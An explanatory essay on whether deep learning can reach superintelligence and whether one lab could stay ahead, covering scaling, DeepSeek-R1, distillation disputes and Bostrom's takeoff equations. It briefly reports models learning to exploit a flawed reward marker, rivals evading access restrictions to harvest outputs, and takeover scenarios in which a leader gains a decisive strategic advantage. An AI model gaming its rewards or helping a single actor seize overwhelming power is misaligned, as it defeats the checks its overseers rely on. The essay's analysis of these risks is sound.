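# Can Deep Learning Reach Superintelligence, and Could One Lab Stay Ahead?

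## The deep learning recipe and the argument about leads

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but deep learning became the dominant approach in AI only after 2012. It underlies the chatbots, image generators and coding assistants that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

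It is unclear whether deep learning can produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and whether a single developer could get there well before the rest and stay ahead. One argument connecting these questions is that if all the leading developers use the same method, they should reach similar results at about the same time, so a head start should not last. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "the same method" means.

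### AlexNet

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. From 2010 the project ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The usual score is the top-5 error rate, the share of pictures for which the correct label is missing from the program's five best guesses. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least a quarter of the pictures wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The winners in those years fed hand-designed visual features into a standard statistical classifier.

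In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*. (The figure of 16.4%, also common, is for the version trained only on the contest's own pictures.) The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes five convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the whole image, followed by layers that combine what the detectors pick up. The researchers trained the network on graphics chips, which do many small multiplications at once and which anyone could buy for playing video games.

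AI Impacts compared the jump with the trend of the two previous contests and estimated that it equaled three, four or six years of ordinary progress, depending on whether one tracks the raw error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. These estimates are rough because the trend covers only two years. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all did, and the best error rate had fallen to 6.7%.

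AlexNet's design was old. Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, writes in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that Yann LeCun, who was building such networks in 1989, would have recognised both its architecture and its training algorithm at once. Karpathy gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, to the software that let researchers program graphics chips, and to the online workers who cleaned the labels. He describes the Toronto team's part as the "final assembly". This matters for leads because others can quickly repeat a leap that comes from shared infrastructure, as they did here within two years. But the Toronto team had published its method in full, and leading companies today often keep theirs secret.

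### The recipe, and what researchers have added to it

Stripped of its pictures, the procedure has four steps.

1. Build a network out of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer.
2. Choose a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For a picture with correct label y, AlexNet's loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to that label. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 on that picture, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of 4.6.
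3. Reduce the loss by gradient descent. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training program moves all the parameters a little in that direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full set of parameters, L the average loss on a batch of examples and η the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch and does the same again, over and over.
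4. Scale up, with a bigger network, more data and more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as these grow, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

Compute has grown so steadily that *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses it to divide up the field's history. The paper sorts 123 milestone systems into a period before deep learning, a deep learning era and a large-scale era. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. It also estimates the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much calculation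 per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need only about a third as much compute to reach the same result. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25, which the study rounds down to tenfold a year.

The same four steps and the same loss can train a language model, with the next word of a text taking the place of the picture's label. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that suits this task. It represents each word using the other words around it, with more weight on the relevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020, a transformer with 175 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word of internet text. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had built that ability in. The independent writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that this supported a radical idea, that intelligence emerges when simple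 units and simple learning rules are applied to enough varied experience at a large enough scale. Part of Gwern's case was that GPT-3 used an old and fairly crude design, so its gains over its predecessor had to come mostly from being 117 times larger.

Later additions changed the recipe more than GPT-3 did. Around 2022 developers began to tune language models on people's judgements of their answers, which made the models usable as chatbots. From about 2024 they trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Much of this training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at, say, a mathematics problem, a program marks the final answers, and gradient descent makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This changes only step 2 of the recipe. The model gets one mark for the whole attempt instead of a correct answer for every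 word, and it produces much of its own training data. Developers have also wrapped models in software that lets them run code, search the web and act on the results over many steps, which turns a chatbot into an agent.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements come increasingly from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Genewein and colleagues observe that it has begun to use as much compute as the original text training, or more. The parameters are still frozen after training, so a model does not keep learning while people use it. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning.

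### Two readings of "the same paradigm"

Much of the disagreement about whether all this is still one paradigm comes from people defining the paradigm differently. The narrow definition covers only scaled-up versions of today's language models, meaning transformers trained on internet text with some reinforcement learning and more compute. The broad definition covers any large neural network trained by gradient descent on a lot of data. The four-step "deep learning recipe" fits the broad definition.

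The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* illustrates the difference by arranging AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s at the root, then modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. One can then ask which ancestor today's chatbots will share with the first AI of human-level generality (usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). LeCun, now a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first such systems may well use deep learning but will not be language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another critic, expects them to combine deep learning with something else. So LeCun rejects the narrow reading but can accept the broad one, while Marcus accepts neither as it stands. *The AI Race* goes further, concluding from a review of game-playing programs, image generators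 and chatbots that current deep learning methods as a group are a poor basis for AGI.

Others draw the lines elsewhere. *Reflections on the state of the race to superintelligence* treats the step from larger language models to longer chains of reasoning as a change of paradigm, whereas in the family tree it is only a small new branch. Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the current paradigm, such as continual learning or much longer working memory, from "paradigm shifts", such as wholly new architectures or ways of training. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present package will not reach human-level AGI without additions, and they expect some of the evolutions to be necessary. That makes them sceptics on the narrow reading but close to the opposite on the broad one, since they think it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast copies of a human-level system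 would amount to superintelligence.

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says nobody knows how large the missing pieces might be. Small adjustments may be enough, or the field may need more insights as big as those behind AlexNet or AlphaZero. AlphaZero was a 2017 program that mastered Go, chess and shogi with one algorithm, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves.

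### What counts as superintelligence, and as a lead

The idea of superintelligence is older than deep learning. In 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a paper that Jeff Kaufman (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

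Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Programs that excel in one domain, such as AlphaGo at Go, do not qualify. This definition rests on a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), which adds up the score V of a system π over all computable tasks μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of a task, so simpler tasks get more weight. Nobody can calculate the sum in practice, but it places intelligence on a continuum, with no sharp line where superintelligence begins. A developer could therefore build a system that is better than the best individuals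 at nearly everything some time before building one that meets this higher standard, and the first lab to reach the lower standard might not be the first to reach the higher one.

"Lead" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity causes more trouble. It can mean a time lag, which is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same level of ability, or a capability gap, which is the difference in ability between their best models at one moment. The gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some scale of ability and its rival is six months behind. The gap is 5 points. If progress speeds up to 40 points a year and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to 20 points. It is then true both that the rival is still only half a year behind and that the leader is pulling ahead.

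The gap also depends on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that evidence on whether cheaper open models are catching up with expensive proprietary ones is sparse and mixed, and that it depends on how much one values different levels of ability.

A lead in compute is a third kind of lead. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that by early 2025 the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Yet between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. A country's total stock of chips is only a loose guide to what goes into its best model, since most chips can serve customers instead. But the comparison shows why it is unsafe to infer a lead in ability from a lead in hardware.

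A durable lead is a capability gap that persists or grows over several generations of models. It does not have to be large enough for the leader to overpower everyone else.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the linking argument runs as follows.

1. Progress in AI, all the way to superintelligence, comes from one recipe.
2. The ingredients of that recipe are widely available.
3. So developers converge: they reach similar abilities at similar times.
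4. So no lead lasts.

People who think superintelligence needs a new kind of AI reject premise 1, and some of them expect whoever finds it first to gain an advantage. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI, which he expects to resemble the brain, will appear suddenly in one place. Astral Codex Ten's reasoning suggests that other labs could catch up. Frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable, already have the chips and a stock of untried proposals, so any of them willing to bet on a new method could scale it up quickly. If that is right, someone who rejects premise 1 can still doubt that a lead would last, at least once the new method is known outside the lab that found it.

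Premise 2 is more plausible for know-how than for hardware. According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot all started between 2021 and 2023, in the United States, France and China. That would be hard to explain if the method were a secret. Abiri adds that researchers change jobs often and that 65.7% of the foundation models released in 2023 were open-source. Opponents of the premise point to data centres that cost billions of dollars and to American export controls on advanced chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that developers are unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without access to rapidly expanding compute, which is a reason to expect leads to last for those who have it. It also finds that companies keep a meaningful part of their gains in algorithmic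 efficiency to themselves, so even know-how spreads more slowly than people often assume.

Premise 1 also can't be defended on a broad reading of "recipe" and premise 2 on a narrow one, because the two premises would then be about different things. On the narrow reading, premise 2 is fairly strong, because papers and downloadable models show the world how to build a language model, but premise 1 is open to the objections of LeCun and Marcus and to doubts about the missing pieces that Genewein and colleagues list. On the broad reading, premise 1 is safer, but premise 2 becomes doubtful because the recipe then covers designs that a single lab may have discovered and kept secret.

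On premise 3, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Developers may end up with similar overall performance ("crowding") or with similar strengths and weaknesses ("monoculture"). The argument about leads requires only crowding. In the paper's mathematical model, a trailing developer is sure to catch up if every kind of investment open to it yields at least some minimum improvement, though it can also catch up without meeting this condition.

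People who believe in a runaway leader reject the step from premise 3 to premise 4. They can grant that everyone uses one recipe and that rivals are close today, but they argue that AI now does part of the research, so a small lead may compound. In September 2026 Hinton, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. An explosion would not necessarily give one lab a durable lead, since several labs might go through it together, depending on the rates involved.

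*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a model that helps show which rates matter. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader's own research advances at speed r and the follower's at speed s, the gap changes at the rate r − s − δG. If, for illustration, r is 2 points a month, s is 1 and δ is 0.1, the gap settles at 10 points. Diffusion alone therefore doesn't eliminate a lead, and this one is durable by the definition above. It would disappear only if the follower's own research became as fast as the leader's.

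If better AI speeds up research so that the leader's speed advantage is proportional to the gap, r − s = kG, then the gap changes at the rate (k − δ)G. With k at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the gap halves about every 14 months. With k at 0.15 and the same δ, it doubles about every 14 months. Much of the dispute over whether the leader will pull away or the pack will stay together is about whether k is larger than δ.

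The answers to the two opening questions combine into four positions.

| | Leads fade | Leads last |
|---|---|---|
| **The recipe suffices for superintelligence** | Labs that share one recipe stay close together. Accepts all four premises. | The leader uses its AI to pull away. Rejects the step from 3 to 4, and sometimes premise 2 because chips are scarce. |
| **The recipe does not suffice** | The recipe falls short and no one pulls far ahead. Rejects premise 1 but keeps the conclusion. | Superintelligence needs a new kind of AI, and its discoverer leaps ahead. Rejects premise 1, and premise 2 for the new method. |

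## The view that labs sharing one recipe stay close together

People who hold this view accept all four premises of the argument about leads. They expect frontier labs to stay within months of each other, because no lab can keep a useful method to itself for long. The view is older than large language models, and its early defenders based it on how technologies and markets usually develop.

### Hanson and Christiano

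In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with the right design might build a program that improved itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. He also expected AI systems to differ so much in design that they could hardly trade what they had learned. For example, two programs that each formed a concept of an apple would encode it differently. Each project would therefore have to do its own learning, and would keep the gains.

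Hanson replied that a new technology usually appears in many competing designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settles on one. Rivals then compete over small variations and can borrow each other's improvements, so groups that share tend to beat a loner who starts from scratch. He also thought that intelligence depended mostly on a huge stock of content, and much less on a few deep insights about architecture. People would have to accumulate that content piece by piece, so nobody would get the chance to leap ahead.

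Hanson was right that the field would settle on a standard design, which turned out to be the transformer. But he was wrong to expect that teams would build up and trade the content their systems needed. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that raw data fed into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet language models got most of their knowledge from raw text. This mistake strengthens his conclusion, because the text was already on the internet, where every lab could download it.

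In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.) He starts by observing that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the best version. If many people are trying to build something, someone will finish the worse version first. That version will be nearly as useful, so it will earn money, attract investment and change the world before the better one arrives. A lab that then builds the better one will have competitors with systems almost as good.

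Christiano made this testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post on his later debate with Yudkowsky, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share nearly all of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact, so a small change in design can sometimes make an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas engineers try to make every version of a product as useful as they can. This answer is reasonable for products that companies sell, but it works less well for abilities that nobody is aiming at, and language models have picked up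 several of those.

Smooth progress alone does not keep labs close together, because the same lab might build both the slightly worse system and the better one that follows it. Christiano's argument also depends on competition and on methods spreading between labs. Even then, a fixed time lag matters more as progress speeds up, including in a takeoff that Christiano would call slow. Six months of growth adds about 9% to output if output doubles every four years, and about 41% if it doubles every year.

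### "We have no moat"

In March 2023 the parameters of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. Two months later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a Google engineer's internal memo titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The engineer wrote that in a few weeks hobbyists and academics had run such models on a phone and learned to customise them on a laptop in an evening. According to the memo, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The engineer also saw little point in secrecy, since Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

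The memo overrated the copies. Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues reported tests of such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge and coding.

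In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans made a case like the memo's, but with an exception for access to capital. He told a conference that there was still no sign of a winner-takes-all effect among AI developers and that models were becoming commodities, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*. By Evans's figures, the four biggest cloud companies spent over $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and were due to spend over $300 billion in 2025. The exception is large because it limits the view to the few developers who can raise the money.

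Sriram Krishnan, an investor who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, compares frontier models to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and several other runners followed within two years. Krishnan thinks frontier models cluster because labs compete intensely, draw on a similar pool of ideas and have roughly similar access to money and chips. Knowing that something is possible helps most when a competitor is nearly there already. John Landy, who beat Bannister's time 46 days later, had come within about two seconds of the barrier in 1952, though people often say runners broke it because Bannister had shown it was possible.

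### How methods spread

Methods spread most openly through published papers. Google described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of training text. Meta built on this result in LLaMA eleven months later.

Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for a new superintelligence lab, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on the reasoning model o1, and Shengjia Zhao, who became the lab's chief scientist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Hiring spreads know-how between labs, but offers that large suggest it's still scarce,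 since Meta wouldn't need to pay so much for methods it could learn from published papers.

Labs also buy from the same suppliers. Most use Nvidia's chips, and many buy training environments, which are simulated, automatically marked tasks on which a model can practise. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. The leaders in effect fund the development of their rivals' tools. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to copying American models have missed this.

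Lambert also expects open models to find it harder to keep up as the leading labs move into fields like law, accounting and healthcare. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, but these fields have much less public material to build tasks from.

Theft is harder to measure because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with technology companies in China. A thief could also steal the model itself. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND describe 38 ways to steal a model's parameters. A rival that obtained them would immediately have an equally capable model. It would not learn how to build the next one,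 though the stolen model might help with the work.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them, using the same next-word loss as for any other text. This works best when the answers include the reasoning, since the weaker model then learns how to reach a solution. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious.

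Finally, a rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works, because it then knows which of its many untried ideas to use its chips on.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Krishnan's example of fast following is the spread of reasoning models after o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. Its long chains of reasoning made a big difference in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

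OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed that the company had used reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. A rival could conclude that the approach was worth a large investment. But OpenAI did not explain what it rewarded or what data it used. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

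DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by a hedge fund, had to work out the rest. Many people guessed at the time that o1 relied on a second network that marked each step of the reasoning, or on a search through possible steps like the one in AlphaZero. DeepSeek tried both, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they failed. Marking failed because a single step of an argument is hard to define and harder to mark reliably, and models learn to exploit a flawed marker. Search failed because a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has legal moves.

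What worked was simpler. DeepSeek took its latest base model, V3, and applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming problems, with rewards for a right final answer and for the correct format. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each attempt gets a score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here mean(r) is the average reward in the group and sd(r) is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, 4 of them are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Standard methods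 train another large network to predict how well the model should do, but DeepSeek avoided the need for one by using the group's average instead.

With this method alone, and no human examples of reasoning to start from, the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began writing longer chains of reasoning without being told to. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so to make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then did the reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 of other kinds. They then retrained the base model on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. On a set of graduate-level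 science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

Other labs were working on the same thing, and several released reasoning models that winter.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1's preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
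| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | January 20, 2025 | 130 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the convergence view. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its account of Kimi k1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's. Like DeepSeek's model, Kimi k1.5 had reached o1's level on the AIME without step-by-step marking or tree search. Two teams found similar methods at the same time, which suggests that such a method was not very hard to find once o1 had shown that one existed.

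However, the 130 days don't include DeepSeek's preparation. DeepSeek had published its group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1's preview, and had spent much of 2024 building V3. Like Landy, it was already close. A lab without a strong base model could not have done the same in four months.

DeepSeek then shared most of what it had learned. It published its method and failed attempts, and released R1's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use the model commercially and distill it. It withheld the training data and code, but within days the AI company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

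The paper also directly compares rediscovery with copying. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same starting model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. For a smaller model, then, copying a strong teacher took less compute and worked much better. Distillation helps a follower catch up, but a leader has no stronger model to copy, and DeepSeek's researchers added that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

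OpenAI and DeepSeek disagree about whether R1 itself benefited from copying. Later in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs. Just Security concludes that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent efficiency gains. *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's training data came from the web and so included text written by other AI systems.

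Both accounts could be partly true, since outputs from OpenAI's models may have improved the base model that DeepSeek started from. But OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, the part that mattered most, so DeepSeek couldn't easily have copied it. R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 71.0% came from training the model on its own graded attempts. This supports the idea that rivals can rediscover a method, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek did so without help.

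### Can labs keep their methods secret?

One objection is that labs have learned from episodes like this and now share much less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 already left out the model's size, design, data and training method, and cited competition as one reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In July the newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after R1, with fingerprint scanners on some doors and strict limits on which employees could know about a project. During o1's development, only staff with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices.

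Companies have also tried to slow the movement of people between labs. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using contracts in Britain that kept some departing staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. California, where most of the American labs are, generally doesn't enforce such clauses, so companies there rely on trade secret law. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to get xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

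The biggest disputes have been over distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September Anthropic reported five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The same month the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

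The Chinese side has rejected the charge of wrongdoing. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Chen and Zhang write for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

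The effect of all this copying is hard to judge. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to transform a mid-sized model, so 200 million exchanges could in principle do a great deal, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those exchanges went into training or what they added. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. A lab that blocked distillation could gain a lasting lead if it were the main reason that followers keep up, but blocking it would do much less if Lambert is right about training environments.

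In early 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and many users called it a cheaper alternative, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. The release is hard to attribute to distillation, because a week is too short to copy a frontier model and train another on it. The article also says there is no suggestion that GLM-5 borrowed from Opus 4.6. Z.ai must have been building its model at the same time, though it could still have learned from Anthropic's earlier models, as could everyone else.

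People who expect convergence answer the secrecy objection by saying that secrets leak or others rediscover them. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that distillation is "an unavoidable problem", because competitors will try to extract the best parts of any new model. Blocking suspicious accounts won't stop it completely. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026) describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* as much harder to prevent than direct attacks. Even when a lab hides a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, rivals may work out the method themselves.

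This reply is strong for methods that a lab has put into a product but weaker for methods it keeps in-house. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made progress on mathematical problems with a project called Q*, which later developed into o1. DeepSeek matched the result about 14 months after that report, and four months after OpenAI publicly showed what the method could do. In 2008, Hanson pointed out that a takeoff lasting two years would give outsiders time to notice and react. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. OpenAI kept the details of Q* secret for about half that long, even though the project's code name was in the news.

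Secrets also don't have to last forever to keep a lab ahead. Suppose a leader makes four important discoveries a year and rivals learn each one six months later. At any moment, the rivals are missing two. If the leader starts making forty a year and the delay stays the same, they are missing twenty. That study of "secret sauce" in language models found that companies keep a meaningful part of their efficiency gains to themselves, which suggests that such a backlog already exists. For rivals to stay close in ability as research speeds up, methods would have to spread faster too, but several of the ways they spread, such as publishing papers and hiring people, are still limited by how fast people work.

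## The view that the leader uses its AI to pull away

If AI systems take over the research, a lab's progress depends less on how fast people read papers, talk to each other and change jobs. The lab's best model helps build the next one, which helps build the one after that. People who expect a runaway leader think a lead of a few months will matter far more once AI systems do the research, and some also expect the lead to get longer.

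### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the growth of a system's intelligence, I, with an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

O is optimization power, the effort and skill applied to improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the amount of effort needed for a given gain in intelligence. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, every gain in its intelligence, I, also raises O, which can make further gains come faster.

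How fast it then grows depends on recalcitrance, R. If effort and recalcitrance are both constant, I rises by the same amount every month. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also halves whenever I doubles, then dI/dt is proportional to I². In suitable units the solution is I = 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at a finite time T.

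Bostrom did not mean this literally. One of his examples reaches infinity after 18 months, and he adds that its assumptions would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends the equations as toy models that don't require intelligence to be a single measurable quantity.

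According to *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He compares these durations with leads in past technology races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. A project with a four-month lead that goes through takeoff in a week finishes before its nearest rival starts. With the same lead but a 30-year takeoff, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

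A project that finishes alone may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could overpower all competitors, whether or not it ever does.

### What a three-month lag is worth

If two labs follow the same curve three months apart, the lag never changes, but its consequences depend on the shape of the curve.

When models improve steadily, the capability gap from a fixed time lead is proportional to the rate of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On this scale, a three-month lead is 6 points if models improve by 2 points a month and 60 points if they improve by 20 points a month.

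If the leader and its rival improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their abilities stays constant. For example, if ability doubles every six months, a leader with a three-month head start is always √2, or about 1.4, times as able as its rival, though the absolute difference keeps growing.

If ability grows as 1/(T − t), the rival does become relatively weaker. With time in months, the leader's ability is 1/(T − t) and the rival's is 1/(T − t + 3), so the leader's ability is (T − t + 3)/(T − t) times the rival's.

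| Months before T | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 13 to 1 |

These ratios need a scale with a true zero, such as the amount of research a lab's AI can do in a month. The ECI has no true zero, so "13 times the ECI score" would mean nothing. The mismatch is also temporary, because when the leader levels off at some limit, the rival reaches the same limit three months later. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader can do something in those three months that the rival can't undo.

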